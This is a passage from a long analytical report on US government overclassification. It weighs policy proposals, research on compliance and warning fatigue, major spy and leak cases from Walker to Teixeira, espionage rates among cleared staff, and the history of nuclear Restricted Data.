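- make each agency spend a sum equal to 10 percent of its classification costs on declassification;
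- let the National Archives declassify other agencies' old records, and double its budget.

The fines and rewards would address the lopsided incentives that lead officials to classify when in doubt, but agencies can't be fined fairly for habitual overclassification until auditors measure it. The 10 percent charge would have raised about $1.8 billion in 2017, enough to pay for far more than the current declassification staff. But unlike Lin's budgets, it would charge agencies for their total security spending rather than for each marking, so an official would save almost nothing by leaving one document unclassified. It would also give agencies a reason to understate costs that they already report erratically.

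In July 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for broad authority to withhold controlled unclassified information from the public, CBS News reported. Transparency advocates warned that this could significantly reduce scrutiny of the largest federal agency. One argument for the change is that officials sometimes classify material improperly because they do not trust the protections for unclassified information, and stronger protections might stop them. People do not need a clearance to handle controlled unclassified information, so moving material into that category could also reduce the number of clearances. But the public would see no more than before, and ISOO's counts of classifiers and classification decisions would not include the newly withheld records.

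## Surveys and experiments on how people treat secrecy rules

Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told a Senate committee that overclassification "leads officials to lose respect for the system and to cut corners" (Goitein 2023). Official counts can't test this claim because they record how many documents agencies classify and how many people they clear, but not how carefully those people protect what they hold. A study would have to measure both how much of a group's material is needlessly classified and how well the group guards the rest. No published study of cleared staff seems to have done both, so the existing evidence addresses only parts of the claim.

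### The CIA's study of its own habits

The closest thing to direct evidence is the CIA's *Secrecy vs. Disclosure* (1976), an internal study released in 2012. It is based on interviews with key staff and the available literature, mainly congressional hearings. It did not include a survey of classifiers or a test of whether several of them would agree on the same document. The study therefore records what well-placed insiders believed, but not how common the classification habits they described were.

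Those insiders described stamping papers Secret as a reflex. If an officer forgot, the secretary did it, and some offices did not own a Confidential stamp. Forms printed "Secret When Filled In" made the attendance cards of openly employed staff secret. The executive order then in force told anyone who thought a marking was wrong to tell the office that made it, but the study found that nobody did. Over fifteen months in 1973 and 1974, the agency recorded 33 abuses of classification, 26 of them overclassification. It kept the reprimands out of personnel files.

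The study concluded that "bad secrets devalue good ones", and many staff had come to think that a Secret stamp alone meant little. Some responded by adding restrictions to papers they cared about, or by finding a way to put an ordinary Secret item into a codeword compartment, rather than growing careless as the simplest version of the respect claim would predict. The agency's central computer recognised about 1,400 combinations of control markings, although the governing directive prescribed only five markings. A Secret report with the tightest of these controls was probably better protected than the average Top Secret document.

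The extra layer then grew too. CIA (1977), the next study in the series, suggested that up to half of the agency's working hours might involve codeword material. The Bulwark's *The Practical Perils of Overclassification*, whose author led airmen, describes agencies reacting similarly today, adding more barriers around Top Secret material because so many people hold clearances.

Staff who distrust a stamp may thus protect some secrets better, but make their colleagues' work harder. The CIA's inspector general estimated that between 1,500 and 3,000 sensitive reports a year never reached the central reference service, and analysts sometimes lacked information they needed. Secrets held by less zealous officers were protected only by the distrusted stamp, and the study did not examine how well those secrets were kept.

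It did find careless handling of Top Secret papers. The agency had lost track of more than 16,000 of them, and it held about 129,500 outside the compartments. Secretaries signed for documents that other people in the unit then read without leaving their names, and photocopying made the numbering of copies ineffective. The author also thought the Top Secret label was overused, and cited a map of Moscow as an example. But Top Secret stamps were far less common than Secret ones, so these lapses are hard to blame on familiarity alone, and poor record-keeping would also explain them.

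A 1974 review by the CIA's inspector general was milder, concluding that overclassification was "not a problem of any serious magnitude". It looked mostly at administrative papers, which the 1976 study described as prone to needless secrecy. The two internal reviews disagreed about much the same material, which is a reason to be cautious about findings based on insiders' impressions.

### What cleared staff say about markings

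Surveys of people with security clearances mostly ask about things other than overclassification. ClearanceJobs' *Defense Community United On Edward Snowden Case* (2013) reports that 75 percent of cleared professionals said Snowden's disclosures had harmed national security. They evidently thought that some secrets matter, but they could still have considered most classification unnecessary. Government Executive (2023) describes a survey sent to about 1,100 facility security officers, who keep track of classified data and cleared employees. When asked what caused them the most trouble, 26 percent chose controlled unclassified information.

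The National Archives' *Security Classification Guide Use Survey* is a questionnaire for derivative classifiers. Its answer options include citing a guide without looking at it and citing the office's usual guide whatever the real source was. The answers would show how seriously people take the rules when they mark a document, but the survey has no question about whether they believe the markings on documents they receive.

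Formal challenges are an indirect sign of what staff think, and by 2016 few of the Pentagon's derivative classifiers had ever made one. The rest may have trusted the markings, not cared, or not known that they could object. Some evidence supports the last explanation. CIGIE (2019), the council of federal inspectors general, reported that most of the classification guides sampled at four of five agencies lacked required elements, such as how to challenge a marking. The Steady State's *An Open Letter to Current Federal National Security Employees Regarding Classification* (2026), from a group of more than 420 former officials, asserts that fewer employees know of their duty to challenge than of their duty to protect. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) noted that most challenges came from just a few agencies, so encouragement within an agency may matter more than what staff think of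 the markings.

Staff have reason to distrust classification markings. When congressional auditors questioned markings at the Pentagon, one of their two main complaints was that similar information was treated differently within the same document (Federation of American Scientists, 2006). But no one has linked such inconsistencies to how readers handle the document.

### Reporting colleagues

Researchers have studied much more closely the duty of people with security clearances to report colleagues whose behaviour might put secrets at risk. For *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (2003), a study for the Defense Department's personnel security research centre (PERSEREC), Wood and Marshall-Mies interviewed 45 security and other managers at 20 agencies and ran focus groups with supervisors and staff. Participants said they would report a clear breach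 but rarely reported debt, drinking or emotional trouble, because they could not see how it threatened national security. They also found the rule too vague to apply.

Of the research on cleared staff, this finding best supports the reasoning behind the respect claim. People obeyed the part of a rule whose purpose they understood and neglected the part that seemed excessive, much as the Coolidge Committee had supposed in 1956. But the part that seemed excessive concerned colleagues' private lives, so the finding applies to classification markings only by analogy.

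People in a focus group may also overstate their vigilance. Wood and Marshall-Mies recount the case of Jerry Whitworth, a navy spy whose colleagues saw him copy a sensitive communications line without authorisation and knew he took classified papers home. They assumed he was catching up on work, and none reported him before his arrest.

Records of what people did look even worse. In *Personnel Security Underreporting*, Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues (2019) took serious events recorded in Pentagon databases and looked for matching entries in the department's personnel security system. They counted a match if a relevant entry appeared within one, two or six months of the event.

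| Event | Share with no matching security report |
|---|---|
| Criminal investigations | 66–73% |
| Sexual assaults | 82–92% |
| Arrests | 86–93% |
| Positive drug tests | 91–98% |

An official had already recorded each event, so the failure often lay with commanders or security managers who did not pass it on, rather than with reluctant colleagues. Earlier PERSEREC work had found that people also stayed silent for other reasons, including group loyalty and a dislike of informing. Experts interviewed for another of the centre's reports, PERSEREC (2019), said that people were not adequately held to account for failing to report. None of this research covered overclassification, but it does show that a clearance and a binding rule together do not guarantee compliance.

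In 2020 MITRE's *Economic Espionage* team observed behaviour directly by sending 300 randomly chosen employees of a company near Washington three LinkedIn messages from a supposed recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary. Each message was more suspicious than the last, and the wording came from real approaches. No more than 39 percent of the employees reported them. In a Carleton University study that Davison (2024) summarised for the water industry, employees wanted to report worrying behaviour, "but not at their own expense", a motive that has nothing to do with how many secrets an employer keeps.

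### Effort and fatigue in ordinary workplaces

Research on computer security outside government suggests how overclassification could erode respect for secrecy rules. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Adam Beautement, Angela Sasse and Mike Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. They concluded that employees weigh the effort of complying against the benefit to themselves and the company, and will put only limited effort into security. Each new rule uses up some of that effort, and once it runs out, people start to look for ways around the rules.

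On this account, a justified rule reduces goodwill as much as a needless one that takes the same effort. Overclassification would then do harm by adding work, even among staff who thought every classification was justified. Seventeen interviews are enough to suggest this effect but not to measure it.

In *Security Fatigue* (2016), Brian Stanton, Mary Theofanos and colleagues, mostly at the US standards institute NIST, analysed interviews with 40 ordinary computer users. They had not set out to study fatigue, but most participants expressed it. People felt overwhelmed by passwords and warnings, put off decisions and chose the easiest option. The participants were looking after their own accounts, without training or supervision.

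*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (2014), by Iacovos Kirlappos, Simon Parkin and Angela Sasse, found a similar pattern in a larger set of interviews, 118 at a multinational company. Employees who cared about security but found the official rules unworkable had devised their own substitutes, much as CIA officers had added unofficial controls to Secret papers. In both organisations, conscientious people improvised protections that nobody had checked because they had lost faith in the official rules.

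### False alarms, repeated warnings and rare targets

Laboratory studies, unlike interviews, can vary how often a signal deserves attention. In the experiment closest to the respect claim, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task while alarms sounded, and set the share of genuine alarms at 25, 50 or 75 percent. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), they reported that about 90 percent of the students responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were genuine. Most of the rest responded to nearly all of the alarms or nearly none.

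If people treated Secret stamps the way the students treated alarms, they would gradually take less care as needless stamps multiplied. The simple model of a reader who weighs effort against harm instead predicts a sudden collapse in care once the share of stamped documents that hold real secrets falls below a certain level. However, the students had nothing to lose by ignoring an alarm, and an alarm interrupts people in a way that a familiar stamp does not.

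People also pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly, even when the warnings are sound. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Anthony Vance and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to track people's attention to computer warnings over a five-day week. Attention fell with repetition and partly recovered overnight. In a three-week field experiment, people also heeded warnings about phone apps less over time, though the decline was smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing. A classification stamp always looks the same, so staff probably stop noticing it even where every stamp is justified.

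People heed some warnings even when they see them often. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt examined more than 25 million browser warnings for *Alice in Warningland* (2013). Chrome users clicked through about a quarter of warnings about malicious sites, but 70 percent of warnings about faulty security certificates. Many certificate warnings come from harmless mistakes in how a site is set up, which may explain the gap. Yet Firefox users clicked through only a third of certificate warnings, so a warning's design matters as well as its accuracy.

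People also miss more of what they are searching for when it is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to find a tool in cluttered images resembling baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

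Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff then showed, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), that the effect nearly vanished if people could correct their last answer, which suggested that they had pressed the wrong key out of habit. In later experiments with harder images, people kept missing targets even when they could correct their answers. The effect also appears among professionals. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe slipped test mammograms into a hospital's normal screening, where cancer is very rare. Radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers there, but only 12 percent when half the cases in a session showed cancer.

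These findings apply only where someone has to find the real secret among other material, such as a reviewer reading old files before release or an analyst checking security alerts for a spy. They don't apply to a clerk who locks up every Secret paper. Even if nine-tenths of stamps were needless, a tenth of the stamped documents would be real secrets, and misses rose only moderately at that share. Real spies account for a far smaller share of security alerts, so the effect is likely to be much stronger there.

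### Why a secret label can still impress

In *The Secrecy Heuristic* (2014), by contrast, Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd reported from a group of experiments that people treat secrecy as a sign of quality. Participants gave secret information more weight than public information when recommending how to handle foreign policy problems. They also thought government documents were better when the researchers described them as secret, and judged other people's decisions more favourably when they were based on secret information.

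Moynihan guessed that officials might have given more attention to the 1960 survey of Cuban opinion if it had been classified, and the experiments make his guess more plausible.

These experiments are weaker evidence against the respect claim. The researchers varied whether a document was described as secret, but not how many secrets participants had already seen or whether the secrecy was justified. They also did not measure how carefully anyone guarded a document, and a person can be impressed by what a secret paper contains and still leave it on a desk. The participants did not handle classified papers every day. A secret document was a novelty for most of them, and the label may well lose its prestige with repeated exposure. The results do show that people give the label some authority at first, so if cleared staff have contempt for it, they probably learned that from experience.

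### What carries over to people who can be prosecuted

Cleared staff who mishandle secrets risk their careers and, in serious cases, prison. In The Bulwark, a former leader of airmen recalled that the airmen worried constantly about losing their clearances and so kept their troubles from their families. Such fear may lead people to follow rules they consider pointless.

The earlier model, in which a reader weighs 1 unit of effort against 5 units of harm, can also show when fear of punishment is enough to make the reader comply. Let s be the share of stamped documents that are real secrets, and let c be the chance of being caught and given a penalty of 50 units. The reader complies when 5s + 50c is more than 1. If inspectors catch one lapse in twenty, the expected penalty is 2.5 units, and the reader complies even if no stamp is justified. If they catch one in a hundred, the expected penalty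 is half a unit, and the reader complies only if more than a tenth of the stamps are justified.

Penalties will therefore probably keep people obeying rules that someone checks, such as those on locked safes, signed logs and guarded doors. The claim about respect is more plausible for rules that nobody can easily enforce, such as not discussing work at home or asking whether a colleague really needs a file. This would fit the Coolidge Committee's observation that breaches of the physical rules were reasonably under control while leaks were not, though the committee attributed the leaks to other motives.

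Findings about attention carry over to people with security clearances better than findings about willingness, because people cannot choose to notice what they have stopped seeing. Radiologists know that a missed cancer can kill, yet they missed a larger share of cancers when cancers were rare. *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners* (2013), another study by Wolfe and colleagues, found the same pattern. The interview studies of companies carry over least, since those employees rarely faced anything worse than a reprimand. Still, the Pentagon's missing security reports show that serious rules can also fail among people with clearances when enforcement is weak.

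### The experiment that nobody seems to have run

A direct test would vary the share of needlessly classified documents and measure how people handle the real secrets. Researchers could recruit several hundred cleared volunteers and give each a week of realistic office work with fictional files. Every volunteer would receive the same 20 documents containing facts that would clearly do damage if released. The share of classified documents that didn't need to be classified would be 10 percent in one group, 50 percent in another, and 90 percent in a third.

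If all three groups had the same number of real secrets, the groups with more needless stamps would also have more stamped documents to handle. To separate the two effects, researchers would need further groups that handled the same numbers of stamped documents, but with every stamp justified. If care fell equally in both sets of groups as the number of documents grew, the cause would be workload, which supports the dilution claim. If care fell further when the extra stamps were needless, that would be the first direct support for the respect claim.

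The researchers would record whether volunteers locked the papers away, used the approved network, and refused colleagues who had no need to know, without telling them which lapses were being counted. Some volunteers would lose real pay for a detected lapse, which would show how far penalties make up for lost respect for the rules. Sandia National Laboratories already runs experiments on related tasks. For example, *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023) studied how software's suggestions affect people who review documents for classification.

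The test would not need to be very large. Suppose that volunteers mishandle 10 percent of real secrets when few secrecy stamps are needless and 15 percent when most are. By the usual standards, the test should have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference and a 5 percent chance of a false positive, which takes about 680 independent handling decisions in each group. If each person handled 20 real secrets and every decision were independent, 34 people per group would be enough. But careless people tend to be careless repeatedly, so the test would need perhaps 100 or more per group.

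A week-long laboratory experiment cannot reproduce years of stamping documents, and volunteers know they are being watched. An agency could complement the experiment with a field trial, correcting the classification guides in some randomly chosen offices a year before the others. Reported violations would be a poor measure of the result, because people seldom follow the Pentagon's rules on reporting. Inspectors would have to check desks, safes and outgoing messages, or send staff test approaches like MITRE's.

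## What leak and spy cases show

Without such an experiment, the closest substitute is the official inquiries into actual losses. For each case, the relevant questions are whether the lost material needed to be secret, whether the person responsible had access that the job did not require, and whether contempt for the rules played a part. Access beyond the job is relevant to the spread claim, while contempt supports the respect claim only if needless classification caused it.

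### Spies whose jobs gave them the secrets

John Walker, a navy radio specialist, began selling the Soviet Union the keys to American naval codes in the late 1960s. After he retired in 1976, he continued spying through people he had recruited, including his friend Jerry Whitworth and his son Michael, until the FBI arrested him in 1985. The keys needed protection because they let Moscow read the navy's messages, and Walker and Whitworth had access to them because their jobs required it.

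A month after the arrests, the defence secretary appointed the Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices, led by General Stilwell. In *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985), the commission avoided discussing the pending prosecutions, so it made no finding about Walker's attitude to the rules, but it did examine the system he had worked in. It thought that the Pentagon classified too much and that need-to-know was "generally not enforced". It also said that in virtually every recent espionage case, a commander or supervisor had known of conduct that might have exposed the spy if anyone had recognised its importance and reported it.

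One of the commission's findings supports the dilution claim. Until 1975 the Pentagon formally authorised everyone who handled code materials and briefed them on their special responsibilities. By then the programme covered hundreds of thousands of people, and the department dropped it because the paperwork seemed to outweigh the small benefits. This removed the control even for the people who held the most valuable keys. The commission wanted to bring it back for a smaller group. However, Walker had started spying while the old programme was still running, so keeping it might not have stopped him.

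The commission also found that clearances had spread too widely, but often for reasons unrelated to how much was secret. Contractors stockpiled cleared employees to help them win work. Managers requested clearances as proof of good character, or so that staff could walk through a secure area without an escort. The extra requests overloaded investigators, which delayed reinvestigations and lowered the quality of investigators' work. The spread claim predicts this harm, but cutting needless classification would have removed only some of the requests.

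Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the KGB in April 1985, when he was in charge of counterintelligence for Soviet operations. His job gave him access to the identities of nearly all the CIA's Soviet agents, which clearly needed to be secret. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported in *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) that ten of the agents he betrayed were executed.

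Ames later had access he did not need. Colleagues began to suspect him in 1989, but the CIA did little to limit what he could read. When the FBI searched his office in June 1993, it found about 144 classified documents, most of them unrelated to his duties. A change to the CIA's computers that autumn gave him still more access.

The case also shows how a long list of people with access slows an investigation. In 1991 a joint CIA and FBI team identified 198 employees who had been able to see the lost cases, and gave priority to 29 of them. Thin staffing caused delay as well. An investigator began looking into Ames's unexplained wealth in late 1989 but left for a two-month course in January 1990, and nobody took over.

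The Ames case clearly involved contempt for the rules. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence described Ames's "disdain for security requirements" and noted that he was never officially reprimanded in 31 years, even though he once left a briefcase of classified papers on a subway train. In the branch of the CIA that ran agents, officers too often dismissed security concerns as "the bureaucratic whining of small-minded administrators". The agency introduced random searches of departing staff in the late 1970s, then dropped them because they were inconvenient.

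The committee blamed this on a club-like culture that excused members' misconduct, and did not mention needless classification. Officers who knew that a leaked name could get someone shot had little reason to think their secrets trivial. A CIA study in 1976 had found that staff stamped papers Secret by reflex. That habit may have added to the contempt, but the Senate's inquiry offers no evidence that it did.

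Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. He exposed Soviet officers who were secretly working for the United States. His job gave him access to much of what he sold, but the bureau's case database also let him read files his job did not cover. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in 2003 that Hanssen had escaped detection because of long-standing flaws in the FBI's internal security, not because he was unusually clever. A commission under William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, had reported the year before that the bureau normally put operational work ahead of security. On that account, the FBI neglected its security rules because it put investigations first.

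### Large leaks from shared networks

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a 22-year-old army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 State Department cables and several hundred thousand army reports on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. More than half of the cables were unclassified, and only about 6 percent were Secret. Robert Gates, then the defence secretary, called the consequences for American foreign policy "fairly modest". But some of the army reports needed protection because they named Afghans who had helped American forces.

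Manning, an analyst of the war in Iraq, did not need cables from embassies around the world but could read them because the State Department had put them on the military's Secret-level network for other agencies to use. The 9/11 Commission had called for this kind of sharing. After the leak, the department cut the connection. Officials had widened access deliberately, so the case is poor evidence that overclassification spreads access. Manning told the court-martial that the leak was meant to start a public debate about the wars, a different motive from contempt for classification markings.

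In 2013 Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, gave journalists a very large collection of the agency's documents. His job maintaining computer systems required wide technical access but did not require him to read their contents. Three years later the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of people with such privileged access.

Some of what Snowden revealed arguably should not have been secret. The National Security Agency had been collecting records of most Americans' phone calls, and James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said in 2014 that the government should have told the public about this from the start. However, the House intelligence committee, which was hostile to Snowden, reported in 2016 that most of the documents had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. Snowden broke the rules because he objected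 to the surveillance, and there is little sign that the amount of classified material influenced him.

The best-documented recent case is that of Jack Teixeira, a young computer specialist in an intelligence wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He posted classified information on Discord, a chat platform, from about February 2022 until his arrest in April 2023, and later received a fifteen-year sentence. The material included troop locations in a current war, which clearly needed to be secret. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) examines both his unit and the wider rules.

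Teixeira needed an account on a Top Secret network to maintain it, but he did not need to read the intelligence on it. Some staff believed a clearance and an account entitled them to look at anything they could find. His unit also encouraged its computer specialists to attend weekly intelligence briefings so they would understand why their work mattered. The Air Force Inspector General judged that these briefings gave them more information than they needed and made it harder to question anyone's need-to-know.

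Members of Teixeira's unit noticed his interest in intelligence at least four times, and supervisors twice ordered him to stop. Three people who knew they had to report him to security officials deliberately did not give the full story, and some members feared that the officials would "overreact". Night crews worked without adequate supervision. His background check had turned up some negative information, but nobody passed it to the unit. The Air National Guard later disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, and removed the wing's commander, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023).

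Inspectors then held feedback sessions with 199 members of the wing and found a culture of complacency. People trusted co-workers without checking their need-to-know, and did not always lock their computers. Four-fifths thought the security training was ineffective, partly because the wing crammed it into one day with other compulsory courses. The inspector general blamed inconsistent instructions and the large number of regulations for confusion about where to report concerns. Too many rules may affect staff in the same way as too many secrets, but the inspectors did not ask whether people thought the wing's documents were needlessly classified.

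The wing does provide some evidence for the dilution claim. Its leaders prioritised immediate tasks, such as processing clearances and granting access, and neglected the rest of the information security programme, which did little of substance before 2023. Clearing people took effort that the wing could have used to monitor their behaviour afterwards. But this supports the full claim only if needless classification created many of those clearances.

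### The 2025 Signal chat

In March 2025 senior officials used Signal, a commercial messaging app, to discuss air strikes on the Houthi movement in Yemen. Michael Waltz, the national security adviser, had mistakenly added the editor of The Atlantic to the group. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, posted the timing of the strikes before they began.

The Pentagon's inspector general reported in December 2025 that the details matched those in a military email marked Secret. Hegseth had the authority to declassify them, but he broke the department's rules by using a personal phone and an unapproved app for official business. The inspector general found that this could have endangered American pilots and called it one instance of a department-wide problem.

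The timing of an attack is one of the most obvious things to keep secret, though only for a few hours. The officials were entitled to know it, and the journalist was there by accident. Overclassification is unlikely to explain why the officials disregarded the rules, because people planning an attack could see why its timing mattered. Convenience is a more likely explanation, and a cabinet member has less to fear from breaking security rules than an airman does.

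### Comparing the cases

| Case | Was the material needlessly secret? | Access beyond the job? | Contempt or neglect of the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | No | No | No official finding |
| Ames | No | Not at first, but later | Yes, by him and his colleagues |
| Hanssen | No | Partly | Yes, across the FBI |
| Manning | Partly | Yes | Not the main motive |
| Snowden | Partly | Yes | Not the main motive |
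| Teixeira | No | Yes | Yes, across the unit |
| Signal chat | No | Only the journalist, by mistake | Yes |

Wide access is a much better explanation for the mass leaks than needless classification. With fewer secrets, there would have been less to copy, but agencies would still have needed people to run their networks. The Snowden and Teixeira cases show that clearance to maintain a system should not automatically include permission to read its contents. Agencies could separate the two kinds of access without declassifying anything.

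Needless secrecy is easier to find among smaller leaks. Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017), written for the Defense Department's personnel security research centre, covers 209 people involved in espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015, seven of them leakers. One was Matthew Diaz, a navy lawyer who sent a legal rights group the names of the detainees at Guantánamo Bay. The Pentagon published such a list in 2006 after the Associated Press sued for it. Herbig notes that when supposedly sensitive information turns out to be already public or merely embarrassing, people lose faith in the system and leaks look more justifiable. This is a version of the respect claim, but it explains spies less well than people who want to inform the public.

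Carelessness appears in several of the cases, but investigators look at a unit only after it has lost secrets. They are likely to find unlocked computers and poor training, which may be just as common in units that have lost none. The Air Force would have had to inspect similar wings in the same way to learn whether the complacency in Teixeira's wing made a leak more likely. None of these inquiries included such a comparison.

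### How often cleared people become spies

Herbig's figures give a rough rate at which people with clearances began spying. Of the 74 people in the study who began spying in the 1980s, 50 held a clearance at the time, or five a year. Stilwell's commission counted 3.8 million cleared people at the Pentagon and its contractors in 1985, so the rate was a little over one known offender per million cleared people per year. Between 1990 and 2015, 37 cleared people began spying, or about 1.4 a year. With three to five million people cleared, that is 0.3 to 0.5 per million.

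Both rates are too low, because they leave out spies who were never caught. The later rate is probably further off, since many spies from those years may still be undiscovered. Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for 30 years before their arrest in 2009. Still, the known rate was lower after 1990 even though the number of clearances rose to its peak in 2013. The number of buyers and their willingness to pay probably matter as well. Money was a motive for 45 percent of the people who began in the 1980s, when the Soviet Union was the main customer, and for 28 percent of those who began later.

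These rates allow a rough estimate of the size of the effect in the spread claim. If needless classification had forced the government to clear a million extra people, and they had spied as often as other cleared people, they would have added about one known spy a year in the 1980s and one every two to three years since. One spy can do enormous damage, as Ames did, but a cleared supply clerk usually has access to less sensitive information than the head of a counterintelligence branch.

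Hiring more contractors after the attacks of September 2001 seems to have changed the mix of spies more than their number. Of the 45 spies who began spying after 1989 and worked for the armed forces, the government or a contractor, 14 (31 percent) were contractors. In 2019, contractors made up about a quarter of all people with clearances. With so few spies, the difference could easily be due to chance.

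Of the 186 people who fitted the traditional pattern of passing secrets to a foreign power, 134 held clearances when they started. Another 30 relied on a former clearance or an accomplice's access. That supports the view that trusted insiders are the main danger, but it doesn't show that they had too much access. Herbig's coders worked mostly from press reports and other open sources. They recorded motives such as money, divided loyalties and disgruntlement, but not whether a person thought most secrets were pointless, so the study can't be used to directly test the claim that overclassification weakens respect for secrecy.

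Leaks are much more common than known spying, and investigators rarely find the people responsible. Herbig reports that agencies referred 153 leaks to the Justice Department between 2005 and 2009, about 30 a year. The department opened 26 investigations and identified 14 suspects, but indicted none. The few leakers whose motives we know are therefore an unusual group. They include people who identified themselves, like Snowden, but perhaps few of the officials who routinely leak to win an argument.

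### Secrets that the government kept

The Moynihan Commission also gave examples of successful secrecy, including American codebreaking in the Second World War and the aircraft that Lockheed developed at its "Skunk Works" from the 1950s. These programmes protected a few facts of obvious importance. Kelly Johnson, who ran the Skunk Works, insisted on keeping the number of people connected with a project extremely small. The U-2 spy plane, developed there, first flew in 1955, less than a year after President Eisenhower approved it.

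The U-2 is evidence against the simplest version of the dilution claim. The CIA and Lockheed built the aircraft in secret within the classification system shortly before the Coolidge Committee called that system overloaded in 1956. A well-funded programme with its own short access list could evidently escape the overload. Secrecy protected the aircraft's development but not its use, since Soviet radar detected it on its first flights over the Soviet Union that year.

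Wartime codebreaking was tightly controlled, but it sometimes involved many people. Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre and America's partner, employed about 9,000 people at its peak, yet the public learned of its main achievement only in the 1970s. Most staff knew only their own part of the work. Even so, John Cairncross, who worked there, passed decoded German messages to Moscow. The United States was also lucky in June 1942, when the Chicago Tribune published a story implying that it had known Japan's plans for the Battle of Midway, but Japan seems not to have noticed. The number of people who knew therefore mattered less than how much each of them knew, and leaked information did not always reach the enemy it was being kept from.

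These successes are also a biased sample. The commission noted that most of the recent wartime examples were still classified, so historians know the older ones best. Small secret programmes also tend to have generous budgets, carefully chosen staff and strong support from senior leaders. Any of these, like the short access list, could explain why they kept their secrets.

Putting information in a special access programme does not always protect it better. The Stilwell commission (the Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices) found that these programmes had multiplied by 1985, and that a few added nothing except an access list. Some contractors told the commission that certain programmes were less well protected than ordinary classified work, because the sponsoring agency had not used its own security experts or had left the main contractor to check its subcontractors. Contractors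 working on several programmes also had to follow different rules for each.

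## What happened when nuclear research was classified as a field

Nuclear research is the closest the United States has come to restricting a whole area of science, rather than single projects as special access programmes do. It imposed the restrictions first under wartime secrecy and then by statute. The historian Alex Wellerstein traces that effort from the Second World War to the end of the Cold War in *Restricted Data* (2021), which he wrote without ever holding a clearance. In his reply to a discussion of the book by Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues (2023) in *Roundtable Review 15-11*, Wellerstein explains that he concentrated on how the secrecy worked because he found its large-scale effects hard to separate from other historical forces. The book is therefore better evidence of what secrecy did to researchers than of what it kept from adversaries.

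### Compartments and spies

Nuclear secrecy began as a voluntary effort. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues outside Germany to stop publishing on chain reactions, so that Nazi scientists would not learn about them. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, added remote sites, code names, false stories, a hidden budget and need-to-know compartments. Secrecy also took on more purposes, one of which, according to Wellerstein, was to keep members of Congress from learning enough to shut the project down.

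Managers on the Manhattan Project told most workers only what their own jobs required. Many of those who enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, learned what it was for only after Hiroshima. But at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, the director, Robert Oppenheimer, let them discuss the whole problem with one another because he thought they would solve it faster. Two physicists there, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, separately gave Moscow descriptions of the plutonium bomb, and a machinist, David Greenglass, passed on sketches of parts. In August 1949, four years after the first American test, the Soviet Union tested a close copy of that bomb. The historian David Holloway estimated that spying had saved the Soviets one or two years.

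Overclassification does not explain the loss of bomb secrets to spies such as Fuchs. The bomb's design clearly deserved protection, the physicists who spied needed much of the information they betrayed for their work, and their motives were political. The case does show that strict limits on what each scientist may know conflict with fast research, since the openness that helped Oppenheimer's scientists also helped Fuchs spy.

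The government also used disclosure as a tool. Days after Hiroshima it published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project, and by late 1946 Soviet scientists could read it in Russian. Wellerstein argues that public attention to basic physics and high-level decisions helped preserve the technical secrets, because it obscured the work of the chemists, metallurgists and engineers.

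### Information born secret

When Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, civilian agencies had no formal classification system. The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered "all data" on nuclear weapons and nuclear power. According to a Physics World review of his book, Wellerstein points out that this wording could apply to new information no matter who produced it. On that reading, a chemist with no government money or contacts could create a state secret by solving a nuclear problem at home. Recent arguments that some AI models may already contain "born classified" information, meaning information that is classified from the moment it is created, rely on the same reading. The government classified privately produced information as recently as 2001, according to Steven Aftergood, who considers the policy constitutionally questionable.

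Because the 1946 definition covered power as well as weapons, it also kept private companies away from reactor technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave them access, and the government later released most information about energy production. Fusion research stayed secret for a few years longer. Time's *Controlled Fusion*, from that period, describes power companies that feared a secret fusion reactor would make their planned uranium plants obsolete. The companies had no way to find out that no such reactor existed.

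Restricted Data is also harder to get released than ordinary secrets. President Clinton's 1995 order made most old secrets subject to automatic declassification, but it did not cover Restricted Data, as David (2007) explains in *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back*. The Atomic Energy Act requires the Energy Department to keep reviewing which topics need secrecy, but nobody has to review the individual files, so a researcher must request particular records. Officials told the Moynihan Commission that the department based 80 to 90 percent of its classification decisions on the Act.

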